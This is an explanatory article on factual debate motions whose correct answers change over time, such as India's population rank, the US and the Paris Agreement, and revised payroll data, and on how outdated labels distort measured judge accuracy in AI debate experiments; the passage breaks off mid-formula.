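# Factual debate motions whose correct answers change over time

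## What a factual debate motion is and how its answer can change

A factual debate motion is a claim about the world, such as "India is the world's most populous country", that two AI models debate in front of a judge. One model argues that the claim is true, the other argues that it is false, and the judge decides which is right. The experimenters record the correct answer beforehand and count how often judges reach it, to learn whether a debate between capable systems can lead a less capable judge to the truth. This measurement depends on the recorded answer being correct, and the recorded answer to a claim about the present can go out of date. The claim about India, for example, went from false to true around April 2023.

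### How a debate experiment works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. A judge who cannot check a difficult answer directly may still be able to follow two experts who attack each other's case. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran a version that later experiments have drawn on. They used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, which the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each debater defended one of two answers and wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge and debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop. Debaters could support their case with short verified quotations from the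 story. At the end the judge gave a probability for each answer and received a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once scores about −0.15 with 90% on the correct answer and about −3.3 with 10%.

Computing that score requires knowing which answer is correct, so the experimenters record a label of true or false for each motion. Judge accuracy is the share of motions on which the judge's verdict matches the label. Without labels, the experimenters could still count each debater's wins, but they would be measuring persuasiveness, not whether the more persuasive side is also the truthful one. Researchers can therefore test debate only on questions whose answers somebody already knows, although it is meant for questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check.

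A judge's accuracy after a debate shows little about whether the debate helped, because the judge may have already known the answer. Experimenters therefore usually have the judge answer without a debate as well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls this baseline the "Naive Judge". The baseline also helps to find questions that a weaker model can solve unaided or may have seen in its training data. Other experiments question the same judges before and after the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This difference of 16.3 percentage points is the debate gain, which is judge accuracy after debate minus judge accuracy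 without it. On its own, 57.6% would look little better than a coin toss. A high final accuracy can instead make debate look more helpful than it was. In one of the study's settings, GPT-5.2 reached 90.4% as a judge, but it had scored 84.9% before the debate, so the gain was only 5.5 points.

The other common baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues one side and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters give the adviser the wrong side half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the ordinary situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debates between humans and 74% of the time after consultancies with humans, but they found no difference when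 GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared the two protocols on claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

These experiments differ in whether their correct answers can change. The text of a science-fiction story is fixed, so the right answer to a question about its plot will be the same in thirty years, but whether a claim about a disease or a technology is true can change as the world does. Rahman and colleagues recognized this danger, and one of their six criteria for filtering claims was the avoidance of "highly time-dependent content".

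### Motions of fact, value and policy

Textbooks on debating sort motions into three types. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, take over the division for a study of online persuasion and define it as follows:

- A motion of fact makes an empirical claim that evidence, data or logical demonstration could in principle settle: "India is the world's most populous country."
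- A motion of value passes judgement on the merit, morality or importance of something: "It is wrong for a state to limit the size of families."
- A motion of policy argues for or against a course of action: "India should count its population every five years."

Only a motion of fact has a label that can become wrong. The case for a more frequent census may grow stronger or weaker as circumstances change, and a debater who relies on old figures will argue it badly, but the motion has no correct answer that can go out of date. Most of what people argue about is value or policy. Chen and colleagues had a language model sort 2,262 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to talk them out of an opinion, and it classified 28.0% as fact, 44.7% as value and 27.3% as policy. Their scheme allowed one type per post, chosen by the claim the post ultimately defends, so a post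 classified as policy may still rely on several factual claims that can go out of date.

### The most populous country

The running example is the motion "India is the world's most populous country". China had long been the most populous country. On 24 April 2023, the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs announced in *India to overtake China as world's most populous country in April 2023* (2023) that India's population would reach 1,425,775,850 by the end of the month, matching and then passing mainland China's.

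The ten-digit figure suggests more precision than anyone had. *India overtakes China as the world's most populous country* (Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth, 2023), the policy brief behind the announcement, called the date approximate and subject to revision. China had taken a census in November 2020, but India's latest dated from 2011, so the UN's demographers had to estimate India's later population from surveys and official records of births, deaths and migration. Other estimates gave different dates. The South China Morning Post reported one by World Population Review that had India about five million ahead by the end of 2022. DW's *India to overtake China as world's most populous country* (2023) reported on 19 April that the UN expected the crossing by the middle of the year or sooner. The UN has since revised its own past figures too. Its 2024 edition has India already ahead by about 240,000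 people in July 2022, although Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) took that edition as confirming a crossing in 2023.

Most of this hardly matters for a label, since the correct answer was "China" in 2020 and is "India" now. For the year or so in between, the right label depends on the source. The gap has widened since then, and JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, now gives about 1.48 billion for India and 1.41 billion for China. A count is still missing. *How India plans to count 1.4 billion people* (Mogul, 2026) reports that India has begun its first census in 16 years. Enumerators in most of the country will count people between 25 January and 28 February 2027, according to *Population Census to be held from Jan 25 to Feb 28, 2027* (Business Standard, 2026). China would regain first place only if the result fell some 70 million short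 of the current estimate, which seems very unlikely, but the label rests on an estimate until the results are out.

Not all answer keys reflected the change. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found that SelfAware, a set of questions for testing language models, still gave China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", so a model that answered "India" lost the point. SelfAware came out in 2023 (in May according to the paper's text, in July according to its table). Its answer was out of date around the time of its release, probably because it was copied along with the question from one of the older collections SelfAware drew on, some of which date from 2016 and 2017. Jiang and colleagues found outdated answers in all five of the question sets they examined.

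### Truth at a time

The sentence "India is the world's most populous country" contains no date, but its present-tense verb refers to the time when someone says it. The sentence was therefore false in 2015 and is true in 2026, although its words have kept the same meaning. Present-tense sentences of this sort are true or false only at a particular time.

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine used the term "eternal sentences" for sentences whose truth value stays the same no matter who says them or when. One can usually make an ordinary sentence eternal by stating the details it leaves to tense and context. An example is "On 1 July 2024 India has more inhabitants than any other country", with a tenseless "has", as in "seven has no divisors except one and itself".

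Philosophers disagree about what the undated sentence "India is the most populous country" states. Temporalists, such as the logician Arthur Prior, hold that it states one proposition, which was false in 2015 and has since become true. Eternalists, following Gottlob Frege, hold that the time of speaking is part of what the speaker says, so the sentence states a new proposition each day, and each one is permanently true or false. Ordinary talk slightly favours the temporalist, since a person who says the same sentence in two different years seems to say the same thing twice. The eternalist can reply that a person may keep the belief she would have expressed in 2015 as "China is the most populous country" and still think today, without contradicting herself, that India is ahead. If that belief were in a proposition that has since become false, keeping it would contradict what she now thinks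 about India.

Someone who labels motions need not choose between temporalism and eternalism. Let *v*(*s*, *t*) be the truth value of sentence *s* when someone utters it at time *t*. Temporalists treat this as the value that one lasting proposition has at *t*, while eternalists treat it as the fixed value of whatever proposition *s* states at *t*. Both give the value "false" for 2015 and "true" for 2026. Recording the sentence, the answer and the time is therefore enough for either view, but problems arise if the time is missing.

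### The dates that matter

Several dates could serve as *t*. The reference date is the date or period the motion is about. The label date is the day someone last checked the label. The run date is the day the debate takes place. Each model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and the debaters' cutoff can differ widely from the judge's. Such gaps arise easily in debate experiments because researchers want a judge that is weaker than the debaters, and an older model is a convenient choice. For example, Carro and colleagues paired Claude Opus 4.5 as debater with judges that included GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B.

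Suppose a team wrote the motion about India in March 2021, checked it against the population figures of the day and labelled it "false". In November 2026 another team takes over the motion and its label. The second team's debaters have training data up to December 2024, and its judge, an older model, has data up to December 2021. The experiment and its cutoffs are invented, but the motion's correct answer did change between 2021 and 2026.

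| Date | Event | Correct answer if asked then |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Label date: the first team records "false" | False |
| December 2021 | Judge's training cutoff | False |
| April 2023 | India passes China, by the UN's estimate of that month | Changes from false to true |
| December 2024 | Debaters' training cutoff | True |
| November 2026 | Run date | True |

The table has no row for the reference date because the motion does not state one. A reader would naturally assume the run date and answer "true". However, the label is *v*(*s*, March 2021), and the judge's knowledge ends in the same year. If the debater on the "true" side cites the UN's estimate and convinces the judge, the second team will score a correct verdict as an error. The first team made no mistake, but its label is now an outdated label, meaning one that was correct at its label date and no longer matches the facts.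 A motion set's publication date cannot replace the label date either, as the SelfAware answer shows.

### Undated, dated and time-invariant motions

An undated motion is in the present tense and has no reference date, so its truth depends on when someone asks. Examples include "India is the world's most populous country" and nearly any claim about who holds an office or a record.

A dated motion states its reference date and, where needed, its source and data vintage (the particular release of a statistic). The running example becomes "According to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2022*, India had more inhabitants than China on 1 July 2023." That edition gives 1,429 million people for India and 1,426 million for China, as Hertog and colleagues report, so the label is "true" and will remain so in 2026 or 2036. A judge whose training data ends in 2021 may still get it wrong, but that would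 be the judge's error. The motion specifies the vintage because statisticians may later revise their estimates for the same reference date. For 1 July 2022, the UN's 2022 and 2024 editions support opposite labels.

A motion is time-invariant if nobody expects its answer to depend on when it is asked. Examples are "There are infinitely many prime numbers" and "India held a census in 2011". The definition is based on expectation because historians sometimes reopen settled events, though a checked proof leaves far less room for revision. Motions on one broad subject can differ greatly in stability. For example, the topics of Carro and colleagues include whether American policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft, which concerns a closed decade. They also include mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones), whose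 safety researchers are still studying.

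## Why answers change, and how fast

Five kinds of change can make a correct label outdated: an event, a shift in a ranking, a revised statistic, new scientific evidence and a new definition. Events and shifts in rankings are changes in the world, and a reference date protects a motion against them. A reference date does not help with a revised statistic or new scientific evidence, such as a clinical trial, because these change what people know about the past. A new definition changes only what a word in the motion means.

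### An event: the United States and the Paris Agreement

The correct answer to the motion "The United States is a party to the Paris Agreement" has changed three times since the climate treaty came into force on 4 November 2016. The United States left on 4 November 2020 and returned on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle reports. It left again on 27 January 2026. The motion was true for four years, false for 107 days, and true for almost five years, and it is now false again. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), the country was still outside the agreement on 17 November 2026.

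A label from December 2020 would be correct today, but only by luck, because the answer has changed twice since then and the label would have been wrong for nearly five years in between.

A country can announce that it will leave a treaty long before it actually leaves. President Trump ordered the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office in January 2025, and many headlines treated the matter as done. The United Nations depositary notice *United States of America* (2025) dates the formal notification to 27 January 2025 and quotes article 28 of the agreement, under which a withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notification. The motion that the United States is a party to the agreement was therefore still true in the spring of 2025, and readers of the notice could already tell the exact day it would become false.

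The United States has also given notice that it will leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. *United States of America* (United Nations, 2026) gives the effective date as 27 February 2027. The motion "The United States is a party to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change" is true in November 2026 but will become false on that date unless the government takes back its notice. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president who wanted to return would then have to rejoin both.

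Adding a reference date to a motion keeps its correct answer from changing. "The United States was a party to the Paris Agreement on 1 January 2026" is true and will remain true regardless of future elections.

### A ranking: India and Japan by nominal GDP

Rankings can change without any single event that a motion writer would notice. Nominal GDP is the value of a country's yearly output at that year's prices. To compare countries, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) converts each figure into dollars at market exchange rates, so a country can fall in the ranking because its currency has weakened, even if its economy is growing faster than its rivals'.

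In April 2025 the IMF forecast that India would pass Japan that year and become the fourth-largest economy. IndBiz's *India set to overtake Japan as fourth largest global economy in 2025* (2025) gives the two figures as $4,187.02 billion and $4,186.43 billion. The gap of $0.59 billion was 0.014% of either total, or a little over an hour's output. Later releases changed the order:

| IMF release | Year measured | India ($ trillion) | Japan ($ trillion) | Larger economy |
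|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2025 | 4.187 | 4.186 | India |
| October 2025 | 2025 | about 4 | about 4 | Japan |
| April 2026 | 2025 | 3.92 | 4.48 | Japan |
| April 2026 | 2026 | 4.15 | 4.38 | Japan |
| October 2026 | 2026 | 4.06 | 4.34 | Japan |
| October 2026 | 2027 | 4.52 | 4.47 | India |

The Federal Reserve's *India and the Global Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) gives the rounded figures for October 2025 and ranks India fifth. The Pioneer's *India drops to 6th largest economy* reports the April 2026 figures, which also put Britain ahead of India. TVN24's *Indie wyprzedzą Japonię. Nowy ranking światowych gospodarek*, a Polish report, gives the October 2026 figures. Japan is therefore now fourth, Britain fifth and India sixth. The Straits Times' *India expected to overtake Japan as world’s 4th largest economy in 2027* reports the IMF's latest forecast, in which India takes fourth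 place next year and Japan falls to sixth. India's lead over Japan in that forecast is about 1%, and a single year of revisions changed each country's 2025 figure by much more than that.

The first three rows of the table all measure 2025. In the twelve months between the April releases, India's figure for that year fell by 6.4% and Japan's rose by 7.0%, partly because the April 2025 figures were forecasts that depended on exchange rates nobody yet knew. The rupee then weakened. Khaleej Times' *India slips to No.6 in global GDP rankings, says IMF* (2026) gives an average of 84.57 rupees to the dollar for 2024 and 88.48 for 2025, with 92.59 expected for 2026. Each of these year-to-year changes lowers the dollar value of the same output in rupees by about 4.4%.

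India's statisticians also revised past GDP figures when they moved the base year of the national accounts from 2011–12 to 2022–23. According to Business Today's *Why India’s economy slipped to the 6th rank according to IMF*, the revision lowered nominal GDP for recent years by between 2.9% and 3.8%, although actual output in those years had not changed.

Forecasts are easy to mistake for results. In December 2025 the Indian government claimed in its end-of-year review that the country had already passed Japan, with a GDP of $4.18 trillion, according to Profit's *India overtakes Japan to become world’s fourth-largest economy* (2025). DW added that official confirmation would have to wait for data due in 2026. Those data showed that India was still behind Japan. India's "2025" had not finished when the government made the claim, because the figure covers the fiscal year to March 2026, as the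 Federal Reserve explains. A team that labelled "India's nominal GDP exceeded Japan's in 2025" as true that December would have recorded an incorrect prediction.

The database behind this ranking comes out every April and October, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2026), so a label taken from one edition needs checking when the next appears.

### A revised figure: US payrolls in June 2025

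In the GDP ranking, revisions to past figures were mixed with changes in exchange rates, whereas US employment figures show the effect of revision alone. The motion "US nonfarm payroll employment rose in June 2025" specifies a country, a measure and a past month, but its answer still changed within about two months of the first official figure.

| Date of release | Change in payrolls, June 2025 | Correct label by that release |
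|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | +147,000 | True |
| 1 August 2025 | +14,000 | True |
| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 | False |
| 11 February 2026 | −20,000 | False |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) first reported a healthy job gain for June. A month later the Bureau (2025) cut that gain by 133,000 jobs and called the revisions for May and June "larger than normal". The September estimate was the first to show a loss for June, according to a document in the hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2025). In February 2026, the Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026) revised the June figure to a slightly larger loss.

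These revisions are routine. The Bureau surveys employers each month and publishes before all of them have replied. About 60% of firms respond in time for the first release, rising to 90% for the second and 95% for the third, according to Horrigan in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*. Late reports from state and local government education accounted for about 40% of the August cut to the June figure. The Bureau also recalculates its seasonal adjustment, which removes regular movements such as teachers leaving payrolls in summer. Once a year, it corrects the whole series against unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly every employer.

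The yearly correction, called the benchmark revision, can be large. The one published in February 2026 lowered the estimate of employment in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, before seasonal adjustment. The average size over the previous ten years had been 0.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). Job growth for 2025 shrank from 584,000 to 181,000, so "US employers added more than half a million jobs in 2025" went from true to false in one morning. The same release turned a gain of 111,000 in January 2025 into a loss of 48,000. The published figure for that month had been positive for a year, so waiting for the third monthly release would not have avoided the error.

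The June figure has not changed since February, because monthly revisions reach back only two months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) revised August and September upwards in its release of 6 November 2026. The next final benchmark revision is due in February 2027 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The last one revised figures from April 2024 onwards, so the next should revise those from April 2025 onwards, including June.

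According to the Bureau, a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. The original gain of 147,000 did, but none of the later figures comes close, so the survey cannot reliably show whether employment rose or fell in June 2025. Even without revisions, a motion about the sign of a number so close to zero is a poor test of a judge. If a motion has to use such a figure, naming the data vintage makes clear which release counts.

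### New evidence: peanuts and infants

The labels of scientific claims can change in much the same way. In August 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy should not eat peanuts before age three. In January 2008 it dropped the advice after finding no convincing evidence that waiting prevented allergies.

A randomized trial then showed that the advice had been harmful. In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recruited 640 infants aged four to eleven months with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They assigned half to eat peanut products regularly and half to avoid them until age five. Among the 530 infants who had a negative skin test for peanut allergy at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic at five, against 1.9% of those who ate them. Among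 the 98 with a mild positive test, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. In January 2017 a panel sponsored by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases reversed the old advice and recommended that infants with severe eczema or an egg allergy start eating peanut at four to six months. The Academy's own 2019 report also accepted the evidence for early introduction.

A labeller who followed the Academy would have marked the motion "Keeping peanuts from high-risk infants until the age of three lowers their risk of peanut allergy" as true in 2000 and false after the trial. Between 2008 and 2015 neither label had good support, so the honest choice would have been to leave the motion out. There is no reason to think the effect of peanuts on infants changed at any point. Adding "in 2000" to the motion would not change the correct answer, because early avoidance was as unhelpful then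 as it is now.

A motion about the advice is different. "The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents of high-risk infants to withhold peanuts until the age of three" became false when the Academy changed its advice. Because that change happened at a particular time, adding a reference date to the motion settles its answer.

### A new definition: Pluto in 2006

Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in February 1930, and for 76 years "Pluto is a planet" was an easy motion to label. On 24 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), meeting in Prague, adopted a definition under which a planet of the solar system must satisfy three conditions:

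- It orbits the Sun.
- It has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape.
- It has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto meets the first two and fails the third, because it shares its part of the solar system with many other icy bodies. The IAU now classes it as a dwarf planet, and the count of planets fell from nine to eight.

In the preceding years, astronomers had discovered Eris, a body of about Pluto's size in the outer solar system, but this did not settle whether Pluto was a planet. A draft definition from the week before the vote would have kept Pluto as a planet and raised the total to twelve by adding Eris, Ceres and Pluto's companion Charon. The facts about these bodies were the same under either definition, and the assembly chose between the definitions by vote. A separate resolution naming Pluto a dwarf planet passed by 237 votes to 157.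 Some planetary scientists still reject the definition, but the IAU has kept it.

When the definition of a term has changed, adding a reference date only makes the motion more confusing. "Pluto was a planet in 2000" is true by the usage of 2000 and false by the definition of 2006, and the sentence does not indicate which to apply. The function *v*(*s*, *t*) from the previous section covers this case if we read *s* with the meaning its words have at *t*. A motion writer who wants a label that stays correct has to specify whose definition applies.

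Definitions of this kind are common outside astronomy. Governments redraw poverty lines, and doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension. Either change can reclassify many people overnight, although nothing about them is different.

### How fast medical evidence changes

Medicine has the best measurements of how quickly claims expire. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews published between 1995 and 2005. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and usually pools their results. The researchers searched for later evidence and recorded a "signal" when it would have changed a review in an important way. A signal could be quantitative, meaning that a main result gained or lost statistical significance or an effect changed in size by at least half. It could also be qualitative,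 such as evidence of a serious harm or a different verdict on whether the treatment works.

Of the 100 reviews, 57 had a signal by the end of the follow-up. The median review went 5.5 years without one, but 23% had a signal within two years of publication and 15% within one. Seven were already out of date when they were published, because reviewers finish their search for studies well before they publish. Counted from the end of the search, only 11% had a signal within two years. A motion writer who takes a label from a new review should therefore measure the label's age from the search date. Reviews of cardiovascular medicine went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

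If the rate is constant, a median of 5.5 years corresponds to a yearly rate of ln 2 / 5.5, or about 0.126. This rate is too high for most factual motions. For example, a treatment still works if its estimated benefit falls by half, so the motion "This treatment works" would keep its label.

Studies that count only the loss or reversal of a conclusion find slower change. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues asked experts to judge 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. The experts considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and the estimated half-life of a conclusion was 45 years. That half-life implies a rate of about 0.015 a year, roughly an eighth of the rate from Shojania and colleagues.

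The rate appears similar for American cardiology guidelines. *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations* (Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2014) compares 619 recommendations of the strongest class with the next edition of each guideline. The next edition kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted the other 10.8%. The first editions date from 1998 to 2007 and the later ones from 2006 to 2013, so the midpoints of the two ranges are seven years apart. Over seven years, a 9.2% chance of being downgraded or reversed is equivalent to a rate of about 0.014 a year. Counting the omitted recommendations would raise the rate to about 0.032.

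The best-known figures on reversed medical practices are much more alarming, but they are not yearly rates. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) found the practice no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse, and 138 (38.0%) supported it. *A Comprehensive Review of Randomized Clinical Trials in Three Medical Journals Reveals 396 Medical Reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered more than 3,000 trials, so about 13% were reversals. Neither percentage applies to medical practice in general, because researchers seldom spend money testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and editors of leading journals prefer surprising results. The 40% is the chance that a practice fails given that someone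 has tested it and a famous journal has published the test, so a motion writer has reason to check whether a large trial of the claim is under way.

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned systematic reviews into 16,501 questions, called MedRevQA. To test whether language models recall superseded answers, they selected the 512 questions on which the medical conclusion had changed over time, called MedChangeQA. This subset is 3.1% of the whole, but that too is not a yearly rate, because a change can appear only where reviewers have returned to the question. MedChangeQA is mainly useful to motion writers as a source of real examples with an earlier and a later answer.

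Some evidence supports a rate of change between 0.01 and 0.13 a year for medical motions, and the lower end is more relevant to true-or-false labels. No comparable measurements cover the mix of politics, economics and technology found in many motion sets.

### The arithmetic of a constant rate

Suppose that a motion's answer changes at a constant yearly rate *r*. In a very short time d*t* the chance of a change is *r* d*t*, whatever has happened before, and the chance of no change at all in *t* years is exp(−*rt*). If the answer can change only once, as when a record falls or a person dies, the label is wrong by year *t* with probability

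1 − exp(−*rt*).

Some answers can change back. The label from 2020 on the Paris Agreement is one example, correct today after two changes. If the answer flips in both directions at the same rate, the label is wrong only when the number of flips has been odd. The number of flips in *t* years follows a Poisson distribution with mean *rt*, and adding up the probabilities of one flip, three flips, five flips and so on gives

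½(1 − exp(−2*rt*)).

With *r* = 0.1, the two formulas give the following results:

| Age of label | Wrong if the change is one-way | Wrong if the answer can flip back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 2 years | 18.1% | 16.5% |
| 5 years | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| 10 years | 63.2% | 43.2% |
| 20 years | 86.5% | 49.1% |

For recent labels, both formulas give results close to *rt*. Over a longer period the results diverge, because a one-way change becomes almost certain, while the label on a motion that flips back and forth ends up no more likely to be right than a random guess.

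An answer often leaves its recorded value and returns to it at different rates. If these yearly rates are *a* and *b* respectively, the label is wrong after *t* years with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*t*)). Setting *b* to zero gives the one-way formula, and setting *b* equal to *a* gives the symmetrical one.

The medical figures allow a partial check. A rate of 0.126 a year predicts that 22% of reviews will have a signal within two years and 12% within one. Shojania and colleagues observed 23% and 15%, respectively. Some reviews may already have been out of date when they were published, which would explain the excess in the first year.

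### When a constant rate misleads

When an answer follows a calendar, the calendar predicts changes better than an average rate, which is only suitable if change is equally likely on any day. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined once in the ten years since the treaty came into force, a rate of 0.3 changes a year. At that rate, the symmetrical formula gives a 35% chance that a label recorded in November 2026 will be wrong two years later. But both exits followed decisions by President Trump, his successor made the decision to rejoin, and the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029. A label of "false" is therefore fairly safe until then and much less safe in the weeks after, since a country that rejoins becomes a party again within 30 days. The calendar is also the better guide for officeholders and for statistics with a known release date.

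An answer is also more likely to change when the figure is close to the threshold. The April 2025 forecast put India's GDP 0.014% above Japan's, so almost any revision could have reversed the order. India's population exceeds China's by about 70 million. Both motions compare two countries on one number, but a single estimate of how often their answers change would be far too low for the GDP motion and too high for the population one.

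An average rate can also mislead when motions change at different rates. If 100 motions with one-way changes each have a rate of 0.1 a year, about 63 labels will be wrong after ten years. If half the motions are time-invariant and the other half change at 0.2 a year, the average is the same, but only about 43 labels will be wrong, because the volatile motions expire early and the rest stay correct. It is therefore better to estimate a rate for each type of motion and add up the expected errors than to apply one rate to the whole set.

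Finally, labels do not expire independently. A single election can outdate every motion about a government's ministers and many about its policies, and a new base year can change a decade of a country's past GDP figures at once. If the rates are right, the formulas still give the right expected number of wrong labels, but the actual number in a given year will vary more than it would if labels expired independently. In a set that relies heavily on one country's politics, few labels may go wrong for several years, and then a large share may go wrong within a month.

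## What an outdated label does to a debate result

*Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a claim about the police chief of Fort Myers, Florida. The claim had been labeled "supported" while the chief was alive, but a web search contradicted the label by turning up a report that the chief had recently died.

The Tool-MAD system checks facts by debate. Its two debaters run on the same language model, but one retrieves passages from a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Neither debater has an assigned side. Each answers that the evidence supports the claim, that it refutes the claim, or that there is not enough information. In the next round, each debater sees the other's answer, rewrites its search query and answers again.

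The debate ends early if the two models agree and their answers pass tests of faithfulness and answer relevance. Faithfulness is the share of statements in an answer that the retrieved documents support. Answer relevance measures how directly the answer addresses the claim. If the debate hasn't ended after three rounds, a third model judges it from the transcript and the average scores.

Jeong and colleagues report that the debaters in the Fort Myers debate compared how recent, reliable and relevant their sources were, and they take this as a sign that debate can cope with changing facts. They do not report the final verdict. If it was "refutes", their scoring counted it as an error, because it requires an exact match with the label.

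They do not name the chief either, but it was probably Derrick Diggs. In *Memo*, Florida's governor, DeSantis (2023), ordered flags to half-staff for Diggs, who had died on 15 February 2023 after seven years in the post. Three of the four collections of claims that Jeong and colleagues used came out between 2018 and 2021, when "supported" would have been the right label.

Neither of Tool-MAD's scores favours newer evidence. An answer that accurately repeats an old article is as faithful to its source as one that repeats this week's news. The judge's prompt does not give a date at which the claim should hold, so the judge has to guess whether the claim is about the present or about when it was labelled.

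A single outdated label can change a system's score by only half a percentage point, because Jeong and colleagues tested 200 claims from each collection. But some of the differences between systems are also small. On the FEVER collection, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, Tool-MAD scored 73.0%. MADKE, a rival system that retrieves evidence only once, before the debate, scored 72.0%. Two outdated labels could account for that difference.

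### If the judge is equally accurate on all motions

Suppose that a share *e* of the labels in a motion set is outdated, and that the judge reaches the true answer with the same probability *a* on every motion. When the label is current, the judge's correct verdicts match it. When the label is outdated, only the judge's mistakes match it. Measured accuracy is therefore

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

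If ten of 100 motions have outdated labels and a judge's true accuracy after debate is 80%, the judge is right on 72 of the 90 motions with current labels and on eight of the other ten. Those eight verdicts count as errors and the two it gets wrong count as correct, so its measured accuracy is 74%. If the same judge is right 70% of the time without a debate, the same calculation gives 66%. The experimenters therefore measure a gain of 8 points from debate, although the true gain is 10.

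The formula can also be written as

½ + (1 − 2*e*)(*a* − ½).

Outdated labels thus move every measured accuracy towards 50% by the same proportion, and they multiply the debate gain by 1 − 2*e*. A judge that does worse than chance therefore looks better than it is. At *e* = ½, the labels contain no information and every judge scores 50%.

As long as *e* is below one half, this kind of error does not change which of two protocols scores higher. If debate beats consultancy on the true answers, it also does so on the measured ones, but by a smaller margin that is harder to distinguish from chance. The number of motions needed to detect a gain grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2*e*)², so with 10% of labels outdated, a team needs about 56% more motions for the same statistical power.

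A team that knows *e*, the fraction of labels that are outdated, can recover the judge's true accuracy by computing (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), where *m* is the measured accuracy. With *m* = 74% and *e* = 10%, the result is 80%. The correction is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on motions with current and outdated labels, which is doubtful when the judge is a language model that learned many of the old answers in training.

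A third possible answer makes the loss larger. In Tool-MAD, a judge who is wrong about an outdated claim may answer "not enough information", which does not match the label either. The judge's mistakes then offset less of the loss than the full (1 − *a*)*e* in the formula.

### If the judge remembers the old answer

Now suppose the judge's training data ends before the answers changed. Without a debate, the judge matches the labels 70% of the time on all motions, including those with outdated labels, where a match means giving the old answer. The debaters can search the web, and after their debate the judge reaches the current answer 80% of the time on every motion.

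Measured accuracy without a debate stays at 70%, however many labels are outdated. Measured accuracy after debate is 80% − 60*e* points, as in the previous case, so the measured gain is 10 − 60*e* points. The gain is 4 points at *e* = 10% and zero at *e* = 1/6. At *e* = 20%, debate seems to lower the judge's accuracy by 2 points.

The actual gain moves in the opposite direction. On an outdated motion the judge alone gives the current answer only 30% of the time, and the debate raises this to 80%. The more answers have changed, the more the debate helps:

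| Share of labels outdated | Measured gain, judge equally accurate on all motions | Measured gain, judge alone remembers old answers | Actual gain, judge alone remembers old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 9 | 7 | 12 |
| 10% | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| 16.7% | 6.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| 20% | 6 | −2 | 18 |

All gains are in percentage points. In the equal case the actual gain is 10 points throughout.

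Both cases follow from one formula. Let *g* be the gain on motions with current labels, and let *c* be the rise in the share of verdicts that give the current answer on motions with outdated labels. The actual gain is (1 − *e*)*g* + *ec*, but the measured gain is

(1 − *e*)*g* − *ec*,

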